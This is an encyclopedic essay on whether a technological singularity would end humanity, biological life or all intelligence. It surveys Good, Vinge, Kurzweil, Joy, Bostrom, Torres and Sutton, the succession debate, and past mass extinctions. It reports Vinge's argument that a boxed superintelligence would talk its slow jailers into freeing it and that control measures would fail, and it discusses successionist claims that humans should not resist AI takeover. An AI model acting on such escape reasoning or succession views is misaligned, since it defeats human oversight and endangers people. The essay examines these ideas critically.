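# Whether a technological singularity would end humanity, biological life or all intelligence

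## What a technological singularity is, and how extinction came into the idea

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by smarter-than-human intelligence, changes faster than humans can follow or control. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and some of them said early on that humanity might not survive it. Whether a singularity would cause extinction depends partly on what counts as extinction. It might kill every human being. It might destroy all biological life, including bacteria, if self-replicating machines replaced living things. Or it might leave no intelligence on Earth, human or artificial.

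The end of humanity, of biological life and of all intelligence would have different causes, so an argument for one may not apply to the others, though writers on the subject often move between them without drawing the distinction. A machine that killed people to stop them interfering with it would not have that reason to kill the microbes in the soil. If machines consumed the whole biosphere, biological life would end, but the machines might go on thinking. Intelligence could also disappear while bacteria survived, if people and machines both perished.

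The fear that machines will supplant people is older than any argument for it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to the English novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 urged people to destroy every machine before machines became the superior race, and to Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots kill everyone but one man. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities before long and, at some stage, to take control. Butler and Čapek did not really explain how machines would get so far ahead, and Turing only sketched an explanation.

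### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than human engineers can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected that it would leave human intelligence far behind and that people would never need to invent anything else.

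Later writers mostly use "superintelligence" for what Good called ultraintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The process that drives the explosion, in which an AI system improves the AI systems that succeed it, is now called recursive self-improvement. It doesn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, because it could run slowly or stall after a while. An explosion requires each round to raise the ability to carry out the next one by enough to keep the process going. Good gave no argument for that premise and wrote only that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

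Good thought machines would probably not stop at the human level. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can already produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he guessed it was "fairly probable" that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine at double the cost.

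Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage usually drop this condition. Good expected the machine, rather than people, to work out how to control it, so nobody would have a method for controlling a machine that was not docile to begin with.

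Even so, Good was hopeful in the 1965 paper, which he opened by writing that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He had been more even-handed in 1959. In a passage that Muehlhauser reprints, he wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. In 1970 he imagined machines carrying on a complex society after people had become redundant and died out. If machines cannot be conscious, he wrote, this would be a "zombie world" with nobody to take an interest in it. He valued such a world at zero, which he still considered better than many past human societies, because most people in them lived in misery.

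By 1998 Good, who had started the discussion, had changed his mind. In a biographical note for a computing award, which Barrat later received from Good's assistant, he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The note adds little to the argument, because it doesn't explain why machines that had taken over would go on to kill people.

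### The end of the human era

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technological progress in mind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word to superhuman intelligence in the 1980s and made it popular.

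In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), all but a few people have disappeared from Earth, possibly through a singularity. His afterword treats this as a plot device. Vinge thought it "very unlikely" that a singularity would be a clean vanishing of the human race, though he noted that such a vanishing would be consistent with astronomers finding no sign of other civilisations.

Vinge (1993) was gloomier seven years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium. He forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces that bind a person closely to a machine, and biological improvement of the human brain. Superhuman minds would speed up progress, including the creation of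 even more intelligent minds. Vinge called this a singularity because people would then have to discard their existing models of the world.

In the essay's summary, Vinge wrote that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He meant the end of human dominance, since he went on to ask how events might go so that people survive. He mentioned physical extinction later, in one short sentence, as "one possibility". He gave it no probability and added that it might not be the scariest outcome, pointing to the ways in which people treat animals. He suggested that a world run by superhuman minds might still use minds of roughly human ability as components of larger systems, and that some of these would be so single-minded that they would be considered mentally ill today.

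Vinge argued at greater length that nobody could prevent or contain the event. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, he reasoned, so a country that outlawed the research would only ensure that another country got there first. The engineer Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, had proposed keeping superhuman machines in physical confinement and examining their results before using them. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than you do. A year of your planning takes about half a minute of their time, so over some years of your own time you would surely find a piece of "helpful advice" that set you free. He thought built-in rules would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition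 would favour the rivals. Earlier in the essay he had also rejected Good's picture of the machine as an invention at humanity's service, offering only the comparison that it would be a human tool about as much as humans are the tools of rabbits.

If all of this is right, people could lose control, but that doesn't settle whether they would then die, and Vinge himself doubted it. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (Vinge 2007), a talk in San Francisco, he still thought a singularity was the most likely course for the next few decades, but he was not convinced that AIs would exterminate humanity. He expected them to be wise enough to keep people as a backup, a kind of intelligence that works without massive connectivity. His host asked how long the dangerous period would last between machines being smart enough to kill everyone and being wise enough not to. Vinge joked, "About four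 hours." His answer assumes that machines would gain restraint along with intelligence, and Good's argument gives no reason to expect that.

### Three meanings of one word

By 2007, people were using "singularity" to mean several different things. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, sorted these meanings into three schools in a post for the institute. The online forum LessWrong associates each school with a writer: accelerating change with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, the "event horizon" with Vinge, and the intelligence explosion with Good.

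Kurzweil's singularity is the steep part of a curve. Technological change feeds on itself, so it speeds up, and on his view it does so smoothly enough to forecast. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he put human-level AI at 2029 and the singularity at 2045, and he repeated both dates in 2024. The event horizon is close to the opposite claim, that nobody can forecast what happens once something smarter than people is making the decisions. Yudkowsky's complaint was that people combine these ideas as if they supported one another, when someone who extrapolates a curve through the arrival of superhuman intelligence has in effect denied that there is a horizon. (The labels are a little rough. Vinge's essay quotes Good and relies on his explosion to produce the horizon.)

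Of these meanings of singularity, only the intelligence explosion includes a mechanism that could lead to extinction. A steep curve of technological progress can be used to estimate dates, but not who will control the resulting technology or what they will do with it. If nobody can know what happens after the singularity, nobody can predict extinction, so a limit to prediction may justify caution but gives no reason to expect one outcome over another. In an intelligence explosion, one system or a small group of them comes to exceed all human ability, perhaps faster than institutions can react. People who cannot outthink a system have little chance of correcting it if it acts against them. This does not explain why the system would act against them, a possibility Good left open by making docility a condition.

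Acceleration alone might kill people by bringing a terrible invention into the world before anyone had a defence against it. The invention would be the direct cause of those deaths, so the argument has to be about that invention and what it can physically do.

Kurzweil expected people and machines to merge, so he expected no war between them. In his late-1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, humans gain near-immortality by becoming one with robotic technology. If everyone did this, biological humans might cease to exist without anyone being killed, and people disagree about whether that would be a loss. The computer designer Danny Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, thought it far more likely that the resulting beings would not be human in any sense we understand.

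### Three technologies and one fear

Joy had met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, and their conversation and an early copy of the book alarmed him. He responded with a long article in the magazine *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which brought the possibility of extinction to a wide readership. The article treated robotics (in which he included intelligent machines), genetic engineering and nanotechnology as a single danger. Joy argued that all three share the potential for self-replication. A bomb explodes once, whereas a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine could make copies of itself and get out of control. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so a small group or a single laboratory accident could do the damage.

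For the danger from robots, Joy drew on the roboticist Hans Moravec. When a land bridge joined the two Americas, northern mammals displaced nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec wrote that robot industries in a completely free market would displace humans in the same way. They would compete for matter, energy and space, driving prices so high that people could not afford to live and would die out. Moravec thought governments could hold this off, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output. Joy also took seriously a passage quoted in Kurzweil's book, and found only on turning the page that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. In that passage, people hand over more and more decisions to machines because machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Both outcomes could happen without an intelligence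 explosion or a machine that sets out to harm anyone.

Joy feared that genetic engineering could lead to a manufactured plague, and nanotechnology to "grey goo", the consumption of the biosphere by tiny self-copying machines. His grounds for the second fear were thin. Physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work, but he changed his mind in 1999, when a friend told him that molecular electronics, the use of single molecules as parts of circuits, had become practical. A molecular circuit is far from a machine that builds copies of itself out of whatever it finds, yet Joy judged the breakthrough to such machines "quite likely" within twenty years.

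The three dangers would also have different outcomes. A plague engineered against people would spare other life and would need no intelligent machine to spread it. Grey goo would destroy the biosphere and might be no more intelligent than mould. Moravec's robots would replace humanity, but intelligence would continue. Joy treated the three together because he expected the same growth in computing power, a millionfold by 2030, to drive them all. But a reader of his article could easily merge the singularity, the plague and the goo into one fear of extinction. Joy ended his survey of the risk by citing the philosopher John Leslie, who had put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and the optimist Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

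### The claims of 2026

In 2026 two senior figures in the AI industry said that the singularity had begun, both using the word in its milder sense. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said so on a podcast released on 25 July, according to Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*. He meant a gradual, "hugely positive" change in which AI takes on more and more research and coding. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) cautions that he was not announcing a system that could improve itself without end. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said so on 17 October in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, quotes Vinge on machines that create more intelligent machines, and adds that AI is already contributing to its own development. But the singularity he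 describes is a speed-up of science as a whole, so fast that people struggle to keep pace, which is closer to Kurzweil's curve than to Good's intelligence explosion. He spoke mainly about the benefits, but said the change could also bring "great peril".

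## Human extinction, the end of life and the end of intelligence

Human extinction is the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*, whether or not anything succeeds the species. The end of biological life is the destruction of the whole biosphere, including microbes. The end of intelligence is the loss of all humans and of every machine or other successor capable of thought, on Earth or wherever they have spread.

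Human extinction would not necessarily end biological life, which existed for more than three billion years before humans and could continue after them. The end of biological life would include human extinction, because humans are living things, and the end of all intelligence would include it by definition. Life could end without ending intelligence if intelligent machines survived, and intelligence could end without ending life if bacteria survived.

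The definition of intelligence here counts only humans and their successors, because people worry about losing minds that can do science or build a city. Crows and chimpanzees also solve problems, so a world that still had them would have some intelligence in the everyday sense. Animals do count when the question is whether anything can still feel, since many are probably conscious.

### What existential risk covers

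The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its usual meaning in 2002. His definition covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Torres (2015) examines this definition in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*. In 2013 Bostrom revised it to cover cases where intelligent life from Earth dies out prematurely, or permanently loses most of its potential to develop in desirable ways. The revised definition excludes extinction that comes after intelligent life has run its course, because that would not be premature. It also requires a value judgement, because people have to decide which futures are desirable before they can tell whether one has been lost.

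Neither version mentions humans. Machines that people build originate on Earth and may be intelligent, so if they killed everyone and carried on by themselves, the extinction half of the definition might not apply, depending on whether a machine can count as "life". If it did not apply, whether the event was an existential catastrophe would depend on whether the machines' future was desirable.

People can also suffer an existential catastrophe without dying. The writer Scott Alexander, in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, described a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI as "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, takes this to mean that never building a superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe. Alexander does not say this in the passage, but Bostrom's definition allows it. Even if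 billions of people lived long, contented lives for a million years, someone with large enough hopes for the future could still say that humanity had lost nearly all of its potential.

Other critics have complained that the definition leaves too much out. *Calamity Theory*, a book on the idea of existential risk, objects in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* that the definition excludes disasters that cause mass suffering across the planet if humanity could recover from them. Bostrom had written in 2002 that calling such a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable. The term covers only permanent harm, so how terrible other disasters are is a separate question.

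### Extinction with and without successors

The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the hope that machines will replace people, classifies extinctions by what follows them. In an article for Salon (2023), Torres used "terminal extinction" for the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, as happened to the dodo, and "final extinction" for a terminal extinction that leaves no successors. Torres also uses "normative extinction" for cases where successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

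These distinctions matter because many futurists use "humanity" to include whatever succeeds us. Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that, on this usage, our species could die out soon without "human extinction" occurring, so long as a successor had appeared. Two people who both say they oppose human extinction might therefore want opposite things. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds no clear agreement among those who write about extinction on what "humanity" means.

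In 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, in an exchange that Torres (2025) reprints in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. Thiel hesitated, said the question had many others implicit in it, and eventually said yes. He then explained that he wanted technology to transform people radically, in heart, mind and body. He was right that the question contains others, because whether the human race endures in that future depends on how much people can change and still count as human. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, avoids this ambiguity by treating extinction and "posthumanity" as separate families of futures. Torres would reply that a posthuman future probably includes an extinction, because ordinary humans would not last long in it.

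### Six cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to particular cases. In the table, "intelligence" means thought at the human level or above, and "consciousness" means that something, human or not, has experiences.

| Case | Humans alive | Biological life | Intelligence | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines keep some humans in a reserve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans have uploaded their minds and the biosphere is gone | Disputed | No | Yes | Disputed |
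| Humans are dead and conscious machines thrive | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Humans are dead and unconscious machines expand | No | Possibly | Yes | Only in animals, if any survive |
| Mindless replicators are everywhere | No | No | No | No |
| Nothing is left | No | No | No | No |

The reserve has the same entries as today's world, because nobody has gone extinct in any of Torres's senses and none of the columns records who is in charge. Bostrom's definition does capture the difference if the arrangement is permanent and leaves people with only a small part of the future they might have had. Some people in the AI industry nevertheless regard a gentle version of the reserve as a fairly good result. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports talking to an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He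 did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo found the attitude common in San Francisco, though she had lived there for only three weeks.

Uploading means copying the workings of a brain in enough detail that a computer can run the mind. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec imagined a robot surgeon doing this to a patient who stays awake. The surgeon scans a thin layer of brain cells and writes a program that imitates them. The patient can press a button to switch between the cells and the program. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the cells and starts on the next layer. In the end the skull is empty, the body dies and the mind runs on a machine. Moravec thought the patient would survive, because he took a person to be a pattern and not a particular body. Someone who thinks a person is a living animal would say that the surgeon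 killed the patient and made a copy. If everyone on Earth underwent the operation, people who share Moravec's view would call it a migration, while people who think a person is a living animal would call it a terminal extinction.

Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman guessed that people would either be a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or merge with it. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.) In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* "I'd love that" about having his own brain uploaded. The Truthdig article concludes that Altman's best case is the extinction of the species. That follows only if merging means that everybody uploads, and Altman's examples of a merge also included becoming close friends with a chatbot.

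If machines replace humanity, humans die out whether or not the machines are conscious, so Torres's terminal extinction applies in both cases. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe distinguishes between them. A future of thriving conscious machines might be desirable, but in 2013 he gave replacement by unconscious machines as an example of an existential catastrophe. The entries for biological life are uncertain because neither case specifies what happens to it. Machines that need no air or food have no use for forests and might clear them for land.

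Mindless replicators and an empty planet have identical entries in the table because the replicators are classed as machines, not biological life. Someone who defines life as anything that copies itself would say that life had survived in the replicator case. But neither planet would have anyone able to enjoy being alive, so on most views of what matters the two outcomes are about equally bad.

### Machines as descendants

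The simplest reason for welcoming machine successors is that they would be humanity's children, as the title of Moravec's *Mind Children* suggests. Every generation hands the world to the next and dies, and nobody regards this as a catastrophe. Machines that people had made and taught would inherit human knowledge, and they might carry it much further than biological children could. In his talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected robots eventually to learn like mammals, model the world like primates and reason like humans. He thought it would depend on one's point of view whether humanity had then produced a worthy successor. According to an Elon University record of a 1995 *Wired* article, he also said that robots are "much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are".

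The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used the same comparison. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) wrote that robots would inherit the Earth, but that "they will be our children". However, his robots would begin as people. He expected that people who wanted longer lives and better minds would replace their worn-out body parts and eventually use nanotechnology to replace their entire brains.

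A machine built from scratch has a weaker claim to be part of the human family than a transformed human does. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) uses this difference to divide people who would accept the end of the biological species. Some want posthumans to be transformed humans, while "AI successionists" would let independent machines take over the world and displace us. Torres counts both groups as pro-extinctionist, though many of them would reject the label. People who hope to transform themselves often say that anyone who prefers to stay biological may do so.

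Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), made the most developed recent case for succession in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His argument has four premises: no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole or decides how the world should be run; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans augmented by AI.

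Sutton then gives a reason to welcome this succession. In his history of the universe, dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. People can make new intelligent beings by having children, but they do not understand what they make. The makers of a designed intelligence would understand it and could change it. Sutton thinks that people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by, and he encourages pride. The abstract of another of his talks, *The future of AI*, calls for people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". NUS News reports that he has described the outcome as an "unalloyed good". He was more guarded with Patel, and allowed that some forms of succession would be bad.

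Even if all four premises are true, they imply only that power will probably pass to something other than present-day humans, not that biological people would die or that it would be good if they did. Patel accepted every premise and was still worried. He pointed out that Nazis were human and that people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis, so kinship alone doesn't make a handover safe. Sutton replied that he is open to change because he thinks the world is in a pretty bad state. Patel said that someone living under the tsar should have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind. He proposed treating AIs as good parents treat children, taking care to make them honest and unwilling to do harm but not planning their lives. Sutton reasonably asked whether there are any universal values to teach them, though parents raise children without settling that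 question.

The philosopher Derek Shiller, whose 2017 paper Torres cites, argued that people have a strong reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so takes only a modest sacrifice. He concluded that people ought to arrange their own extinction if artificial creatures could have far better lives than humans can and humans would use up resources those creatures need. His argument does not rely on kinship, but it does require that the successors really have better lives, that the sacrifice be modest, and that the duty to benefit possible future beings extend to making way for them. Daniel Faggella, who interviewed Sutton for his own podcast, holds a related view. He calls the kind of being people should try to create a "worthy successor", and Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes him as believing in a moral duty to create a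 superior species and then step aside.

Some opponents try to explain such views psychologically. According to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay from October 2025, people building a technology they fear need to relieve the tension, and believing that humanity is not worth keeping can help them do so. That may explain why the idea has spread among engineers. Shiller's premises could still be true even if people have psychological motives for believing them.

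### Deaths and consent

The most obvious objection to machines replacing humans is that people would die. If machines killed eight billion people to take their place, the machines' later happiness would not undo the killing. This objection is strong against a violent takeover but does not apply if people gradually chose to upload themselves, or had fewer children until there were no more. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which the species ends, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. A peaceful replacement removes much of what is bad about the process, and whether anything bad remains depends on how one judges the state.

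Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known argument that the state of being extinct matters most. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He claimed that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing the last 1 per cent also prevents all future people from existing. Critics reply that people who never exist cannot be harmed, so extinction is bad only because of the deaths and suffering that lead to it. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, use Parfit's comparison to explain why they consider extinction uniquely terrible. But if extinction is bad because future value is lost, successors with lives worth living could supply that value, so neither Parfit's view nor its usual rival gives a reason to regret humanity's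 painless replacement by happy machines.

Anyone who objects to that must think that the human species, or something particular to it, matters for its own sake, as many people seem to. A person can want their language or family line to survive without believing it is the best in the world, and can feel the same about humanity. They may also think that the living owe it to earlier generations to continue what those generations began. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of being a "speciesist" for preferring humans to machines. How serious that accusation is depends on whether preferring one's own kind is more like racial prejudice or loyalty to one's family.

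Musk now sounds closer to Page. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk did not say in the post what should happen to humans afterwards.

Torres's main objection is that nobody has asked everyone else. Torres claims that almost no one wants a superintelligence or any other digital successor to take over, and puts the number opposed at about 8.3 billion, which is roughly the whole world population. That figure is rhetorical, and Torres cites no survey, but it would still be surprising if most people favoured their own replacement. Sutton agrees that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with the first premise of his argument, that succession is inevitable, partly because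 no one can act for humanity as a whole. If no one can stop succession, it will also happen to people who refuse. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton proposed, at a talk in Toronto, that humans should not resist the rise of AI, which would make a right to refuse of little use.

Even if every living person chose to upload their mind and the biosphere were then used to make computers, the animals in it would not have consented.

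### A society with nobody in it

The hopeful picture of machine descendants assumes that they would have experiences. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society far richer and more technically advanced than ours, with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on the planet today, but in which no being is conscious or has welfare that matters morally. He called it "a Disneyland without children". It is close to the "zombie world" that Good valued at zero.

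Bostrom also described how such a society might come about without anyone wanting it. If uploaded minds competed for work, a mind that handed its arithmetic to a specialised program would do better than one that did the sums itself, and the same might be true of planning, negotiating or noticing mistakes. If the most efficient programs for these jobs have no experiences, competition could favour firms with ever fewer conscious parts, until only the efficient programs remained, while the economy kept growing. This could happen only if intelligent work does not require consciousness, and nobody knows whether it does.

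Intelligence concerns what a system can do, and consciousness concerns whether it feels like anything to be that system. Humans have both. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that any system that processes information in the right way would be conscious, whatever it is made of. According to integrated information theory, experience depends on a system's physical structure, and an ordinary digital computer would have almost none even while running a perfect simulation of a human brain. Moravec's patient would wake up inside the machine if functionalism is right, but if integrated information theory is right, the machine would report feeling fine without the patient being conscious in it. Asking the machine would not show which view is right, because an accurate copy would give the same answers in either case, and a machine that had learned from human writing could describe feelings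 without having any.

Consciousness alone would not make the successors' future good either. They might be miserable, in which case an empty universe would be preferable. Or they might feel mild satisfaction while pursuing something that no human could see the point of, without friendship, curiosity or humour. Someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter would accept that world if it was pleasant enough, but someone who thinks that a good life needs more would count it as a great loss, and perhaps as Torres's normative extinction.

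### Disagreements about facts and about values

Most public argument about AI and extinction is about what will happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, and compared the optimists with the pessimists. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic, and the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun, an optimist about AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. The finding is weaker on values, because speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value judgements unstated and the models had to infer them.

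The argument over replacement doesn't follow this pattern, at least between Sutton and Patel, who agreed on the forecast but disagreed about how to feel. Their disagreement was partly factual, since Patel wanted to know what the successors would be like and whether people could influence that. But no experiment could settle whether a species has a claim on the future because it was there first. Sutton wants people to avoid feeling entitled in this way. The same goes for whether the good lives of successors can make up for the deaths of the people they replace, and whether an impartial view of the universe should outweigh attachment to one's own kind.

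Whether a successor would be conscious is a question of fact, but there is no accepted test for it, whereas a good survey could show how many people would agree to be replaced. Two people with the same values could agree that a future full of happy minds would be very good and one without minds worthless, yet disagree about handing the world to a particular machine because only one of them believes it is conscious. If they handed it over and the machine felt nothing, nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

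## How a singularity compares with other catastrophes

No disaster in the past half-billion years has ended biological life, and none in recorded history has come close to ending humanity. A singularity that ended either would be worse than any disaster known to geologists or historians. The worst of those disasters killed on an enormous scale, but each left survivors, and researchers have a fair idea why.

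### What survived the worst disasters

The largest extinction since animals appeared came at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, when volcanic eruptions in Siberia heated the oceans and left much of the water without oxygen. The palaeontologist Steven Stanley estimates that about 81 per cent of marine species died, after separating the final crisis from an earlier one and leaving out species that would have died out anyway. He points out in University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *New study revises estimate of the greatest mass extinction* (2017) that more than 220 families of marine life survived. Not all specialists have adopted his figure, and *The timing and nature of marine ecosystem recovery* gives a range of 81 to 94 per cent. Popular accounts often give 96 per cent, which Marshall, Reddin and Dunhill (2023), in *Forty years later*, trace to the upper limit of an old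 estimate.

During the end-Permian extinction, shallow water became lethally warm while deeper water lost its oxygen, so a marine animal's chances of survival depended on where it lived and what it could tolerate. Land animals also suffered heavy losses. Only three of 41 genera of therapsids, the group that includes the ancestors of mammals, are known to have survived, according to *Distributions of extinction times from fossil ages and tree topologies*. Plants may have escaped a mass extinction. *Delayed recovery of non-marine tetrapods after the end-Permian mass extinction* estimates that marine ecosystems took five to eight million years to recover.

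The asteroid that struck Mexico 66 million years ago did its damage much faster. It started wildfires and threw up enough dust, soot and sulphur to stop photosynthesis, perhaps for a few years, and temperatures may have fallen by 26 °C or more. Hatfield, Allen and colleagues, in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*, put the loss at 76 per cent of species, including every dinosaur that was not a bird. The survivors tended to have shelter and something to live on in the dark. Small mammals could escape the fires underground, and *Phoenix from the Ashes* suggests that they then got through the winter in torpor, a state in which a hibernating animal may use less than a twentieth of its normal resting energy. Birds that could eat seeds still had food after fresh plants had gone. *Night lizards survived the Cretaceous–Palaeogene mass extinction near the asteroid impact* reports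 that these lizards survived even in the region around the crater.

Past disasters have been much smaller. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351. Some people caught the plague and recovered, others lived where it barely spread, and the outbreak did not reach the Americas or Australia. The diseases that Europeans later carried across the Atlantic were deadlier, killing about 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas, according to research cited in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025). The same review found no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. The disease would have to reach nearly everyone, and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached.

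A nuclear war could kill more people than any past disaster, mostly through hunger. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and dims sunlight for years, so crops fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report one team's estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after a war between India and Pakistan. Another team expects less soot and a milder outcome. Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive. Distance from the likely targets would help some survivors. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* models how New Zealand might feed itself if all its trade stopped.

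If a disaster killed 99 per cent of humanity, about 80 million people would remain, far more than a species needs to recover. The survivors would also tend to be the people least exposed to the disaster, so a somewhat worse version might not kill them.

### A limit on natural risk

Humans have lived through every natural hazard of the past 200,000 years, including any that nobody has identified. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this record to work out how dangerous nature can be. Suppose that the chance of extinction in any one year is m. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − m, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − m)^T. With T at 200,000, the result depends heavily on m:

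| Yearly risk of extinction (m) | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | About 79% |
| 1 in 87,000 | About 10% |
| 1 in 14,000 | Less than one in a million |

If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have been extremely unlikely to survive this long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly lower than that, and probably lower than 1 in 87,000, which is about 1 in 870 per century. The 10 per cent in the table is the chance of surviving this long if the risk were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the risk is that high. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, goes back about 2 million years. That longer record lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000, if the survival of those earlier species is a fair guide to ours.

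Humans would find a long record of survival behind them even if they had been extraordinarily lucky, because nobody can look back on a history in which their own ancestors died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this bias matters by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own past. If the extinction rate were high, most species that got that far would have done so unusually quickly, and their record of survival would be short. The long human record is therefore evidence against a high extinction rate. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the limit of 1 in 14,000 by a factor of only about 1.2.

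The argument fails if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, because then every species able to ask the question would see a long record of survival, however dangerous its past. The paper treats this fixed schedule as implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so development elsewhere might have gone faster too.

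The calculation applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over the whole period. For a new technology, T is the time that people have lived with it. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and a species facing a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 36 would have about a 10 per cent chance of surviving that long. No superintelligence exists yet, so T is zero and (1 − m)^0 is 1 whatever the value of m. Humanity's survival so far is therefore no evidence of whether the first superintelligence would be harmless or kill everyone.

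The Cuban missile crisis shows how easily a human invention could push the risk of extinction above the limit for natural causes. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in 1962 at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their near-certain upper limit for all natural causes combined. The calculation depends on two guesses, Kennedy's estimate and the one-in-a-thousand figure, but nothing in the previous 200,000 years rules them out.

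### Blind hazards and adaptive agents

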